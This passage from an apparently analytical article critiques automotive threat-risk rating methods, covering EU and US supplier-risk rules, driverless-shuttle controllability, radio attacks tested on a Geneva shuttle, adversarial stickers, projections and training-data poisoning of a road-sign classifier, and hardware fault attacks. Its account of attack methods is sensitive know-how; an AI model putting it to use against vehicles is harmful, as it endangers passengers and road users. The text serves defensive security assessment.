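In three of the 14, the attacker is a hostile country that corrupts the training of the driving software, pressures a vehicle maker or pressures a supplier. In the other eleven, the attacker is called only "an attacker" and has no stated motive, as in an ordinary TARA.

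Because the experts could take intent into account, this is a likelihood rating, unlike anything in ISO/SAE 21434. Outsiders can't tell whether "medium" means once a decade or once a century, since the method is in an internal document. All 14 top risks share the same two grades, so the ratings don't show whether a poisoned update is a greater risk than an overheated battery.

The experts gave spying by high-risk suppliers a lower impact score because such data collection is already happening. This reasoning also looks odd, because ongoing spying is a reason to raise the likelihood and has no obvious bearing on the harm it does.

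### Suppliers who already have access

The ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox (NIS Cooperation Group, 2026), the guidance released with the assessment, describes the attackers. It lists state-linked groups, organised crime, hackers for hire, hacktivists and insiders, and adds high-risk suppliers as a separate threat agent. A high-risk supplier is likely to face interference from a country outside the EU. The signs include close links between the supplier and that country's government, laws that put no democratic check on the government, and an ownership structure that gives the state influence over the supplier.

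A supplier can also be high-risk because of poor security practice, unreliable delivery or refusal to cooperate with audits, which have little to do with intent. The category therefore mixes companies that a state might use in an attack with companies that are merely careless. In *The EU has introduced a new tool to strengthen the security*, the Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB calls the toolbox "strictly actor and technology-agnostic". The criteria do apply to any country, but a category defined by ties to a foreign government is hardly neutral about who the attacker is.

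The toolbox's treatment of probability is weaker. The group concentrates on skilled attackers because they can do the most harm, and concludes that those who are also highly motivated should be "treated with priority as the most probable ones". Attackers' greater capacity for harm is a reason to prepare for them, but it doesn't make them more likely to attack.

For a high-risk supplier, however, the risk depends almost entirely on intent. An outsider who wanted to send every shuttle a malicious update might need a month, several experts, strictly confidential knowledge of the signing process and bespoke equipment. That totals 4 + 8 + 11 + 7 = 30 points, or very low feasibility. The company that writes and signs the updates already has all of it. An engineer who scored only what the company lacks would get a total near 0, or high feasibility. The attack is the same in both cases, and the five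 factors give the engineer no basis for choosing between the two scores.

Regulation 155 widens the gap because manufacturers carry out their own risk assessments and are unlikely to list their own management among the attackers. The NIS Cooperation Group finds that a supplier can bypass many of the controls that type approval requires, and that manufacturers check the content of their own updates, so nobody else would catch a malicious one.

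The evidence for access is good. In 2022 a tractor maker remotely disabled vehicles stolen from Ukraine during the war. Several car makers sell remote immobilisation as an anti-theft service. In 2025 a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that would let the manufacturer stop the buses remotely.

None of these cases shows a government ordering a manufacturer to cause harm. The NIS Cooperation Group acknowledges that manufacturers are unlikely to abuse their access, because the reputational damage and legal consequences would be severe. It argues that government coercion weakens this protection, and describes the result as a "black swan" event that is "not highly likely" but would be devastating. A black swan usually means something so rare that past experience gives no warning of it, which is hard to reconcile with a likelihood of medium. The experts seem to have let the size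 of the harm influence both grades.

The assessment isn't binding. The group recommends that the Commission and member states reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, above all for driving software, communications and any controls that accept remote updates. A draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission presented on 20 January 2026, would give such judgements legal force. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026), the risks the draft covers include the likelihood that a foreign country influences a supplier to disrupt a service or hide weaknesses in a product. Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT supply chain* explains that the Commission or at least three member states could ask the group for an assessment, due within six months, and that the Commission could then formally designate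 a country as a cybersecurity concern.

### The American rule

The United States went straight to a ban, in a Department of Commerce rule that took effect in March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) prohibits certain deals involving connected vehicles if the technology comes from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over.

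The legal test is whether a class of deals poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk to national security or to people in the United States, and it sets no probability. American regulations already listed six foreign adversaries, meaning governments or persons with a record of serious hostile conduct, and the Bureau of Industry and Security chose two of them for this rule. The Bureau says it chose them mainly because both countries can legally compel companies, including car makers and their suppliers, to cooperate with their intelligence services, and both have a current or growing part in the connected vehicle industry. The industry presence matters because a hostile government without any products in American cars would have no privileged access to them, even if it had a motive to attack.

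The bureau also offers evidence of intent, which the EU's assessment largely lacks. It says that China has already planted malware in American critical infrastructure networks and has set military modernisation goals for 2027. A state that prepares sabotage in one network may well prepare it in another, but this isn't evidence of an attack on a car or of how often one might happen.

The Bureau of Industry and Security first considered six vehicle systems but, partly in response to public comments, narrowed the rule to two: hardware and software for external connections, and software for automated driving. It dropped battery management, although overheating batteries are among the EU's top risks. According to the bureau's guidance, the rule covers only passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) because the supply chain for commercial vehicles is so complex. A heavier driverless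 shuttle would fall outside the rule, regardless of what a foreign government might want to do with it.

The software ban applies from model year 2027 and the hardware ban from model year 2030, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. From model year 2027, manufacturers with sufficient ties to China or Russia also can't sell new connected vehicles with the covered systems, even if they build them in the United States.

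The first deadline also affected American companies. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford asked for permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus. The ban applies by country, but the rule allows exceptions, so officials can consider vehicles individually.

Congress may widen the ban. A bill under discussion in July 2026, the Connected Vehicle Security Act, would consider who owns a car maker, which could affect companies based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the bill needed substantial revision (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). In early December, members of both chambers announced an agreement on it.

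Vimal (2026) reports in *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* that the draft bill covers the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bans would begin in January 2027. Stumpf, in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, expects the House to vote in the second week of December, with a two-thirds majority needed. Neither chamber had passed the bill when IANS published *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* on 4 December 2026.

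Senator Elissa Slotkin, one of the bill's sponsors, told reporters that the matter concerned both economic and national security and that millions of jobs were at stake. Four lawmakers from two car-making states could reasonably support the ban for the jobs alone, so its progress through Congress is weak evidence about how likely any government is to attack a vehicle.

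## What changes when no human is driving?

Under the example approaches in ISO/SAE 21434, the hospital shuttle would get the same attack feasibility rating as a family car if attacking either took the same time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment. But the shuttle has no driver to steer it back when it starts to drift. A roadside attacker can also change where it goes by deceiving its cameras and laser scanners (lidar), without breaking into any computer.

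Human drivers protect a car against many attacks without knowing it. If an attacker feeds a car false satellite positions, the navigation screen shows the wrong street and the driver ignores it. A level 3 vehicle can still hand over to its driver, but only if it detects that something is wrong. The operator of a level 4 vehicle may be watching several others, and a level 5 vehicle has no human to help.

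### Early methods that count the human

In *SarA*, Monteuuis, Boudguiga and colleagues (2018) argued that existing methods did not support fully autonomous vehicles. They added the attacker to the attack tree, which usually shows only the steps of an attack. They also introduced a measure of whether the driving system can observe the attack, and tried the method on vehicle tracking and emergency brake failure.

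Observation matters because the easiest attack to carry out may also be the easiest to notice. If an attacker makes the shuttle's position reading jump by fifty metres, the reading does not match the wheel speed and the shuttle can reject it. Shifting the reading by a few centimetres a second takes more skill, so engineers using attack potential would rate this attack as less feasible, although it is more likely to put the shuttle on the pavement. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* gave the same maximum risk value to an attack that almost never triggered the car's monitors in simulation and to four cruder attacks that triggered them most of the time.

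*TARA+* (Bolovinou, Atmaca and colleagues, 2019) includes controllability, a concept from functional safety, in its impact rating for attacks on level 3 vehicles, so an attack that the driver can easily correct gets a lower rating. Benyahya and colleagues object that this does not work for levels 4 and 5 because it assumes a driver who can intervene. The objection is weaker for level 5, where engineers could treat every attack as uncontrollable. At level 4, they would have to judge what a remote operator can do, which depends on the connection and on how many vehicles the operator is watching.

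### A sixth factor in the feasibility score

Benyahya and colleagues put the human into the feasibility rating instead. Their method, TARA 2.0, adds the SAE level to the five factors of attack potential:

F = t + e + k + o + q + l

Here *t* is elapsed time, *e* is expertise, *k* is knowledge of the target, *o* is window of opportunity, *q* is equipment and *l* is the automation level, which represents the driver or remote operator who might step in. Each factor scores from 0 to 3, so *F* ranges from 0 to 18. A low total means an easy attack. Benyahya and colleagues rescaled the thresholds to fit the extra factor.

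In TARA 2.0, time, equipment and the human operator can each add up to 3 points to the score, whereas in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 time can add 19 points and equipment only 9. A watchful operator can therefore affect the TARA 2.0 score as much as the years an attacker spends preparing.

Benyahya and colleagues tried the method on the driving computer of a level 4 vehicle, for a project that plans to carry passengers and goods. They worked at the design stage from a generic architecture and identified 14 assets. A Microsoft tool generated 550 threats from a diagram of the computer's data flows. The researchers deleted duplicates, such as the same threat in both directions of one connection, and threats that existing security controls could adequately handle. They grouped the rest by asset into 40 threat scenarios, which they also checked for threats to privacy.

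This reduction makes the work manageable, but anyone who deletes a threat because a control already handles it is assuming, before any rating or test, that the control works. Benyahya and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool's vehicle template does not fully cover automated driving, so the 550 threats may leave out some of what is new about a level 4 vehicle.

They worked through two threats in detail, and one was an attack on satellite positioning with six possible attack paths. On one path, the attacker feeds false positions to the driving computer through the vehicle's internal network. Its attack feasibility is medium at level 4 and could rise to high at level 5, where no operator can step in. (The method also scores how objective the experts were.)

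The rise from medium to high follows from how the researchers defined the score, not from any measurement of how often an operator notices a false position. They observe that *o* and *l* are correlated, especially for attacks on board. An operator in the cabin leaves the attacker less time alone with the wiring, which affects *o*, and can stop the vehicle, which affects *l*, so the score may count the same person twice. The level describes the vehicle, but the operator's usefulness depends on the attack. An operator can stop a drifting shuttle but may never know that someone is copying its passengers' location data. If engineers apply *l* to every path, they will rate the data theft as harder at level 4 than at level 5 for no good reason.

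### Does controllability belong in likelihood or in impact?

*TARA+* counts the human in the impact rating and TARA 2.0 counts the human in the feasibility rating. With real probabilities, the choice would not matter. Suppose *a* × *p* attacks a year take effect (attempts times the chance of success), and a human then averts the crash with probability *c*. The expected number of crashes a year is

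a × p × (1 − c)

In an invented example, attackers try once in ten years, half the attempts work, and an operator averts eight crashes in ten. That gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 crashes a year. Without the operator, the rate would be 0.05, five times as high. The result is the same whether engineers apply the factor (1 − *c*), here 0.2, to the likelihood or to the harm, as long as they count it once.

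There is a good argument for counting the operator's chance of intervening as part of likelihood. If the attacker wants a crash, an operator who stops the shuttle has defeated the attack. Engineers also rate feasibility separately for each attack path, and the operator's chances differ between paths. An operator can easily notice a sudden jump in the shuttle's reported position but may miss a slow drift, though either could put the shuttle on the pavement.

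The argument for counting the operator's effect under impact rests on the standard's definition of feasibility as the ease of carrying out an attack path. An alert operator doesn't change the equipment or skill an attacker needs to send a false position, but does make the shuttle stop in the road instead of mounting the pavement. Engineers already list those outcomes as two damage scenarios with different impacts. The choice between impact and feasibility also affects how carefully suppliers must work. The cybersecurity assurance level does not depend on the feasibility score, so if a maker removed the operator and counted that only under feasibility, the required rigour would stay the same.

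Keeping controllability as a separate factor, as EVITA did, is better than either. It lets engineers see what they have assumed about the human and change that assumption for each attack, which they will often need to do because *c* can depend on the attack. For example, jamming the shuttle's mobile connection also cuts off the remote operator. Attacking a hundred shuttles at once leaves most of them without help if the control room can steer only five.

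According to *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025), the way safety engineers usually classify risk in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) does not account for driving automation. As a result, parts that contribute nothing to automated driving must meet stringent requirements when used in an automated vehicle, even though they work and fail exactly as before. This makes them more expensive to develop and harder to reuse.

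### A real shuttle, rated and then attacked

Few researchers have been able to compare such ratings with an attack on a real level 4 vehicle. A team at the University of Geneva did so with a shuttle from a public transport trial (Benyahya, Bergerat and colleagues, 2023, *Symbiotic Analysis of Security Assessment and Penetration Tests Guiding Real L4 Automated City Shuttles*). The shuttle carried up to 15 passengers at an average of 18 km/h within a 38-hectare area, and the law still required a safety operator.

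The team followed the TARA in ISO/SAE 21434 and used attack potential to rate feasibility. They rated 28 of the 35 attack paths as high feasibility, 2 as medium, 5 as low and none as very low. With four in five paths rated high, the feasibility ratings do little to separate easier attacks from harder ones, so the ranking of risks depended mostly on the impact ratings.

Five attack paths reached the maximum risk value of 5. In two, the attacker alters data the shuttle exchanges with the manufacturer's servers over the mobile network. In the other three, the attacker targets the on-board computer by exiting the manufacturer's program with the keyboard supplied in the vehicle, swapping the hard drive, or starting the computer from a USB stick. Removing the safety operator would make these cabin attacks even easier, because a passenger could then be alone with the keyboard.

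The researchers tested none of those five paths and instead chose four radio attacks that an unskilled person could carry out from a distance with free software and a programmable radio costing 520 Swiss francs (about $565). The shuttle was parked on a restricted site, and they had no access to its logs.

| Test | Rated feasibility | Risk value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send false satellite-positioning signals | High | 3 | No visible effect in six attempts |
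| Jam satellite positioning | High | 1 | Worked |
| Imitate a mobile phone mast to read the shuttle's data | High | 3 | Captured only encrypted data |
| Jam the mobile network to force the shuttle onto 2G, which is easy to decrypt | High | 3 | Cut the connection, but the shuttle did not switch to 2G |

The team simulated the shuttle's true location, a point four metres away and Geneva's lake fountain. They tried each position when the shuttle had just been switched on and when it was already receiving genuine signals. A phone and a tablet nearby accepted the false position within 30 seconds every time, but the shuttle's display showed no change. The radio may have been too weak, the antenna on the roof may not have received the signal, or the shuttle may have a defence. Without the logs, the researchers could not tell which.

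The tests showed that jamming satellite positioning and the mobile network was as easy as the team had estimated. Reading the shuttle's data was much harder than its "high" rating suggests, because the manufacturer encrypts the whole connection. The team had rated that attack without knowing what protection the manufacturer used, so the rating reflected how easy it is to set up a fake mast but not whether an attacker could learn anything from it.

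The jamming result casts more doubt on the impact rating. The team rated the impact of losing satellite positioning as negligible, which gave it the lowest possible risk value. Yet they report that the shuttle stops immediately when it loses the signal, so anybody with a cheap radio could halt the service. They rated other attacks that stop the shuttle as moderate. They recommend a mode in which the shuttle can drive itself to the roadside without any connection. They note that remote control would not solve the problem, since an attacker could jam that link too.

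Benyahya and colleagues conclude that tests from outside cannot confirm whether the shuttle's defences are sufficient. Four tests on one parked shuttle, two of which had the expected effect, are also too few to estimate how often a high rating is right. But the team did learn from them that the attack it had ranked last in its TARA was the one that most clearly worked.

### Deceiving a vehicle without touching it

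The Geneva tests used radio. An attacker at the roadside can also target perception, the software that turns camera, lidar and radar data into a picture of the road. Much of this software relies on machine learning, meaning it has learned from many examples what a pedestrian or a stop sign looks like. An attacker can make an object disappear from the picture, add one that isn't there, or change what the software takes an object to be.

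The NIS Cooperation Group, in its EU assessment of January 2026, lists several demonstrations. In 2018 researchers misled image-recognition software with black-and-white stickers on road signs. In 2020 others projected the figure of a pedestrian onto the road, and a manufacturer's driver-assistance system braked for it. The same researchers hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, which made a car stop in the middle of the road.

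CVSS and the attack-vector approach, two of the standard's example approaches, are a poor fit for such attacks. Both start with where the attacker connects to the electronics, but someone holding up a poster doesn't connect to them. If engineers class the poster as a physical attack, they have to rate its feasibility as very low, which is clearly wrong because the attacker needs little more than a printer.

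Attack potential gives more sensible results, though they can change suddenly. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian takes no expertise or secret knowledge, only ordinary equipment and less than a day, and anyone can stand beside a public road. It scores 0, so its feasibility is high. A sticker designed to fool one particular shuttle's software might take an expert (6) a month (4) and confidential knowledge of the software (7), for a total of 17, or medium feasibility. Once the designer publishes the image, anybody can print it, and the score falls to 0.

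### Which attacks would people really use?

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) tries to estimate how likely attacks are from how easy they are to carry out. Chakraborty and Chen reviewed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 that described physical attacks on perception, and sorted the attacks into eight types. They define a type's "daily-life risk" as the likelihood that somebody will use it in real life. One low-risk example is a laser attack that works well but needs about $10,000 of equipment, which is hard to carry and visible to everyone in the street.

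They score each type on how easy it is to deploy, how hard it is to notice and how little it costs. Each score is 1, 2/3 or 1/3, where 1 is the most favourable to the attacker, and the risk is the product of the three scores.

| Attack type | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Cheapness | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image, such as a photo of a pedestrian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch stuck on an object | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
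| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped solid object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound waves that disturb the camera | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The printed image ranks first because anyone can put one up and pass it off as an advertisement. This ranking is plausible, and it is useful to a manufacturer with a limited budget because it puts the laboratory attacks with the most impressive equipment last.

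The numbers are not probabilities, although Chakraborty and Chen write them as such. They define the risk as the probability of an attack given all its characteristics, and calculate it by multiplying the probabilities given each characteristic alone. Probabilities do not combine in this way, even if the characteristics are independent. Suppose attackers use posters with a probability of 0.1 and none of the three characteristics changes this. Each of the three probabilities is then 0.1, and their product is 0.001, a hundred times too low. If the scores were probabilities, a score of 1 for the printed image would also mean that somebody is certain to use it.

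Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that the values are subjective and that proper ones would require a user study. They identified seven characteristics but have used only three so far, leaving out effectiveness, or how often the attack works. A poster that fools no vehicle would therefore score as high as one that fools them all. Like attack potential, the scores also omit motive, so they rank attacks by how convenient they are for someone who has already decided to carry one out.

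The ranking can also become outdated quickly. Projected light scores low partly because people would notice a projector, but the billboard demonstration needed no projector at the roadside. The NIS Cooperation Group reports that in 2025 researchers deceived the lidar of vehicles driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. An attacker at that distance is much harder to spot than one standing at the kerb.

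### Measuring effort against machine learning

A manufacturer might hope to replace such judgements with measurements. Schröder and Breier (2024) tried this in *RMF* for an attack that corrupts a road-sign classifier during training. They trained a small neural network on a public collection of German road signs, then altered half of the training images so that the network learned to give the wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 94 to 6 percent.

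Schröder and Breier recorded that the attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes) on a home computer, using 9 percent of the processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no way to combine these figures into one value for the attacker's effort, because steps, seconds and gigabytes have no common unit. They advise reading the steps, time, computing resources and damage separately.

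Attack potential has the same difficulty, because time and expertise have no common unit. The standard converts both into points by convention, which gives a convenient single total but obscures the difficulty. The conversion can determine the result, as it did when half a year's work changed the rating of the shuttle's mobile unit from high to very low. Engineers who rate attacks on machine learning have no comparable convention for converting computing time or the number of altered images into points.

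Schröder and Breier's figures also leave out the hardest part for an outsider, which is getting access to the manufacturer's training data. Seventeen minutes on a home computer is enough only for somebody who can already replace half of it. A supplier, or a hostile state with influence over one, might manage that, but a vandal couldn't. The window of opportunity factor in attack potential accounts for this access better than anything they measured.

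### Tests on production cars, and the missing incidents

Attacks on perception also work on cars that people can buy. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an attack on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. (T2I means text-to-image, AI that draws a picture from a description.) Researchers drove each car past a manipulated sign ten times per scenario, on a sunny afternoon, with the sign either straight ahead or to one side. They counted a run as successful if the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning, and 97 percent of runs succeeded overall.

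Commercial systems can remember where they have seen a sign, so one successful attack might have carried over to every later run. To prevent this, the researchers drove away after each run and made sure that the memory was clear. Their result is good evidence that such an attack works repeatedly in good weather. It doesn't show how the attack performs in rain or at night, or whether a car would act on the false sign. The driver of these cars could see that the displayed 5 km/h made no sense and ignore it. A driverless shuttle that took its speed from the same software would need another source, such as a map of speed limits, to catch the mistake.

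Attacks on a vehicle's onboard AI seem to have happened only in tests. The NIS Cooperation Group wrote in January 2026 that no attack directly targeting this AI had been recorded. The experts it consulted still considered such attacks plausible, and the group lists deception of the driving software among its 14 top risks. The experts mostly scored risks involving the sensors themselves lower, because the group attributes the harm in the tests to the software that interprets sensor data.

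The tests show that *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, can be high, at least for the sign-recognition systems in ordinary cars. No attacks have been recorded, which suggests that *a*, the number of attempts a year, has been low. Manufacturers shouldn't rely too heavily on that record, because few driverless vehicles have been on the road to attack, and the NIS Cooperation Group warns that an attack of this kind would be hard to prove. After a crash, investigators might find that the shuttle had braked for a pedestrian who wasn't there, but if somebody had already taken the poster down, the braking would look like an ordinary software error.

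## How far can the ratings be trusted?

The Geneva team checked four of its ratings by attacking a shuttle. Manufacturers rate hundreds of attacks but can test only a few, so they rely on the rating scale for the rest. This is reasonable only if easy attacks get high ratings and different engineers give the same attack the same rating. Researchers and suppliers have studied both conditions, and the results are mostly discouraging.

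### Physical attacks on hardware

Breier and Hou applied the three example approaches in Annex G to attacks that need physical access to a part, such as reading a chip's memory through a maintenance connection. The attack-vector and CVSS approaches rate every such attack very low. With CVSS the cause is *V*, the weight for the attacker's position, which is 0.20 for a physical attack. The other three weights are highest when the attack is simple (0.77), needs no access rights (0.85) and needs nobody's help (0.85). Their product is 0.556, so

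E ≤ 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91

The "very low" grade covers scores up to 1.05, so no physical attack can be rated higher. If the weight for physical attacks were 0.24, the easiest ones would score 1.10 and be rated "low".

A physical attack on a shuttle whose open factory connection exposes a key shared by the whole fleet gets the same feasibility rating as one on a shuttle that keeps the key in a chip that a laboratory has tried and failed to break. In both cases, the risk value can't exceed 2 out of 5. In Breier and Hou's gateway example, all seven physical attack paths, including the open port to the shared key, had a risk value of 1 or 2, so a company that acts only on risks of 3 or more would have ignored them all.

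Breier and Hou also examined ten attacks on automotive components, such as remote keys, immobilisers and control computers, that researchers had published between 2008 and 2025. All ten succeeded, although both approaches would rate them very low because they involved physical access to a part. In eight of them, the attacker obtained a secret or software common to many vehicles, or defeated a check that other protections relied on. These cases show that a very low rating can be badly wrong, but they can't show how often hardware attacks work, because Breier and Hou picked them deliberately and included no failed attacks.

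Attack potential, the third approach, can distinguish the open connection from the well-protected chip, but its result depends heavily on which attacker the engineers assume. Breier and Hou scored four kinds of hardware attack against parts without special protection. The "first attacker" must work out the method, while a "follower" repeats a published method with the same equipment.

| Kind of attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower with own vehicle or spare part | Follower in a workshop | Follower at somebody else's vehicle |
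|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open connection | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Disturbing the supply voltage | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Measuring power consumption | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Disturbing the chip with electromagnetic pulses | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The attack with electromagnetic pulses can receive any of the four ratings, although the chip stays the same. The first attacker gets 17 points for up to six months of work, 6 for expertise and 4 for specialised equipment, a total of 27. A later attacker who repeats the attack needs at most a week, which reduces the points for time from 17 to 1 and the total to 11. Limited access raises that total to 15 in a workshop and to 21 for someone who has to remove and replace the part unnoticed. If the impact is major, the risk value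 ranges from 1 to 4.

Some of this variation is justified, because publication and access change the effort an attack takes. However, a TARA usually records one rating per path, and a reader who sees "very low" can't tell whether the engineers considered a follower. The grades are also narrow compared with these effects, since medium covers six points and low five, while publication can change a score by 16 points and access by 10. The scores are Breier and Hou's own judgements, based on published attacks, and they acknowledge that other analysts may choose different levels.

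### Credit only for tested protection

A very low rating for a hardware attack implies that the part resists it, even if nobody has checked. Breier and Hou propose that, until there is evidence of resistance, engineers score the attack as if a follower were attacking an unprotected part, and assume the widest access that any relevant attacker could have. Engineers would also treat the necessary knowledge as public, unless evidence shows that an attacker couldn't get it from a spare part.

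The evidence they need depends on the stakes. If the harm is moderate and limited to one vehicle, a written argument is enough. If it is major or severe but limited to one vehicle, they need at least a summary of a laboratory evaluation. They need full test results on production-like hardware if major or severe harm could spread to other vehicles, or if the attack defeats a central check such as the one that verifies software at start-up. They also need full results when a summary would otherwise be enough but someone has already published an attack on the same family of parts.

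A supplier's description of its countermeasures doesn't count as evidence. Breier and Hou cite a cipher with a check designed to detect a single altered bit. The check failed against lasers, which typically alter several neighbouring bits at once. A safety certificate doesn't count either, since researchers have induced faults in microcontrollers certified to ASIL D, the strictest safety level.

In their gateway example, the keys that authenticate safety-relevant messages score 27 points if the supplier provides an evaluation summary, which makes the feasibility very low and the risk value 2. Without the summary, the same chip scores 8 points, which makes the feasibility high and the risk value 5.

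The drawback is that a maker may pay to test or redesign parts that were already strong. Breier and Hou can't say how often this would happen, because all ten attacks they studied had succeeded. The extra cost seems justified for a key that opens a whole fleet, since treating a weak key as strong could affect every vehicle. It is harder to justify for the many parts whose failure would harm only one vehicle, so the lighter requirements for those parts are sensible.

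### Disagreement between analysts

*A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (2022), by Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, describes the first months of using ISO/SAE 21434 at a tier 1 supplier, a company that sells directly to vehicle makers. According to Breier and Hou, the supplier's staff found that attack potential gave inconsistent and often unrealistic results. They singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently, and proposed modified scales.

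This is practical experience, not an experiment, and some of the confusion may have come from using a new standard. But a difference of one level on a single factor can be enough to change a rating. In the earlier example, breaking into the depot to connect a device to the shuttle's wiring scored 17 points, which is medium. An analyst who considers the window of opportunity moderate instead of difficult gets 11 points, which is high. One who thinks the attacker must be an expert instead of merely proficient gets 20, which is low. Because the attack's impact is severe, these three ratings give risk values of 4, 5 and 3.

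To measure such disagreement, several teams would have to rate the same item independently from the same documents. Breier and Hou leave this to future work, and they haven't measured whether their rules make analysts more consistent. Some evidence comes from vehicle safety, where Benyahya and colleagues cite a workshop by Khastgir and colleagues in which participants' experience and cultural biases influenced the results of a HARA. Engineers doing a TARA have to imagine an attacker as well as a hazard, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more closely.

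### Simulating the window of opportunity

*WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the disputed factor by simulation. According to Breier and Hou, Kamtam and colleagues found that the standard's window of opportunity does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones.

An invented example shows why it helps to simulate traffic. Suppose an attacker in one car wants to reach another car by Bluetooth, with an assumed range of 50 metres. If the attacker overtakes 10 km/h faster than the target, the cars are in range for about 36 seconds. At 2 km/h faster, they are in range for three minutes. An attack that takes one minute would work only in the second case. On the scale that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, the window of opportunity would be rated easy in both cases, because the attack needs less than a day and only one target.

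Kamtam and colleagues modelled one attacker and one target on different motorways in the United Kingdom, in two scenarios. They combined prior information with simulated data to estimate the probability that an attack through a given technology succeeds. Anyone who doubts the result can change the assumptions and rerun the simulation, which they cannot do with an expert's opinion.

The simulation still starts with an attacker who is already on the road and wants to attack, so it can improve estimates of how often attempts succeed but not of how often they occur. It also covers only one of the five factors, so engineers still have to judge the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge and equipment.

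### Replacing one scale with another

Many companies use HEAVENS threat levels in work that is supposed to follow ISO/SAE 21434. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, DVCon 2025) tests whether these levels are interchangeable with the standard's attack feasibility ratings. All three work for exida, which carries out assessments against the standard.

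HEAVENS has no elapsed time factor, so the study set the time score to half the sum of the other four factors, on the reasoning that an attack that is harder in other ways should also take longer. It also mapped the five HEAVENS levels onto the standard's four grades by counting the top two as high. The four factors have four levels each, which gives 256 combinations. The study reported the same rating for 189 of them and a difference of one grade for the other 67, and concluded that HEAVENS threat levels are an appropriate substitute.

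Their printed rules can't produce these figures, however. If the time score is half the sum of the other factors, the total is one and a half times that sum. Any combination whose other four factors add up to 17 or more then exceeds 25 points and is rated very low. There are 150 such combinations, but HEAVENS has at most 35 in its lowest level, so at least 115 must get different ratings, not 67. Some ratings differ by two grades. For example, an attack that needs an expert, confidential knowledge, a moderate window and standard equipment totals 25.5 points, which is very low, but has a HEAVENS score of 6, which is medium.

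The software used for the comparison may have applied different rules from the published ones. The paper is also inconsistent about which scale gives the higher rating in 55 cases and which does in the other 12. This matters because a company whose substitute scale rates attacks too low may leave out a needed defence.

Even a correct comparison would prove little, because the time formula removes the main difference between the scales. For example, taking over the shuttle's mobile unit scores 11 points on the other four factors, so the formula adds 5.5 points for time and the rating is medium. The rating was very low with the engineers' own time estimate.

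### Scoring the experts

Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven steps they identify in a standard TARA depend on expert opinion. Their method, TARA 2.0, therefore adds an "objectivity index" to each attack path:

O = (c + r + m + p) / 4

Here *c* is the experts' certainty, *r* is peer review (whether one group or several did the analysis), *m* is the use of measurable criteria or automated tools, and *p* is impartiality. The experts score themselves from 0 to 1 on each.

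Benyahya and colleagues calculated the index for two attack paths, one in which the attacker feeds false positions to the driving computer and one in which the attacker links vehicle data to a person. Both paths scored 1 for peer review, because several experts took part, and 0.5 for impartiality, because the experts came from vehicle manufacturers. The false-position path scored higher on certainty, because such attacks are well documented, and on measurable tools, because software helped identify the threat.

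The index gives managers information that a risk value alone doesn't, such as that manufacturers' own staff did the rating. But it leaves the impact and feasibility scores unchanged, so it cannot correct a biased rating. Overconfident experts will also give themselves a high score. And because the index is an average, a team that scores zero for impartiality and full marks on the other three parts still gets 0.75. Peer reviewers won't catch a mistaken assumption that they share with the raters, such as that the depot is always locked.

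Benyahya and colleagues plot impact, feasibility and objectivity on three axes and prioritise attacks with high impact, low effort and high objectivity. This moves well-publicised attacks up the list and attacks that experts understand poorly down it, which repeats the "TV news effect" that Casey warned about at Intel. A low objectivity index would be more useful as a reason to gather evidence about an attack than as a reason to postpone addressing it.

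### Ratings by a language model

Since experts can disagree, a manufacturer might hope for more consistent ratings from software. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a system built on the language model GPT-4. Engineers supply a threat scenario and a description of the vehicle's components, software versions and connections. One agent (a copy of the model with a particular role) drafts attack steps for each component. Another joins them into an attack tree and sends back parts that don't fit. A third scores every step on the standard's five factors, guided by similar steps that experts have already scored. Each path gets the most demanding level of each factor among its steps, and the easiest path sets the scenario's rating.

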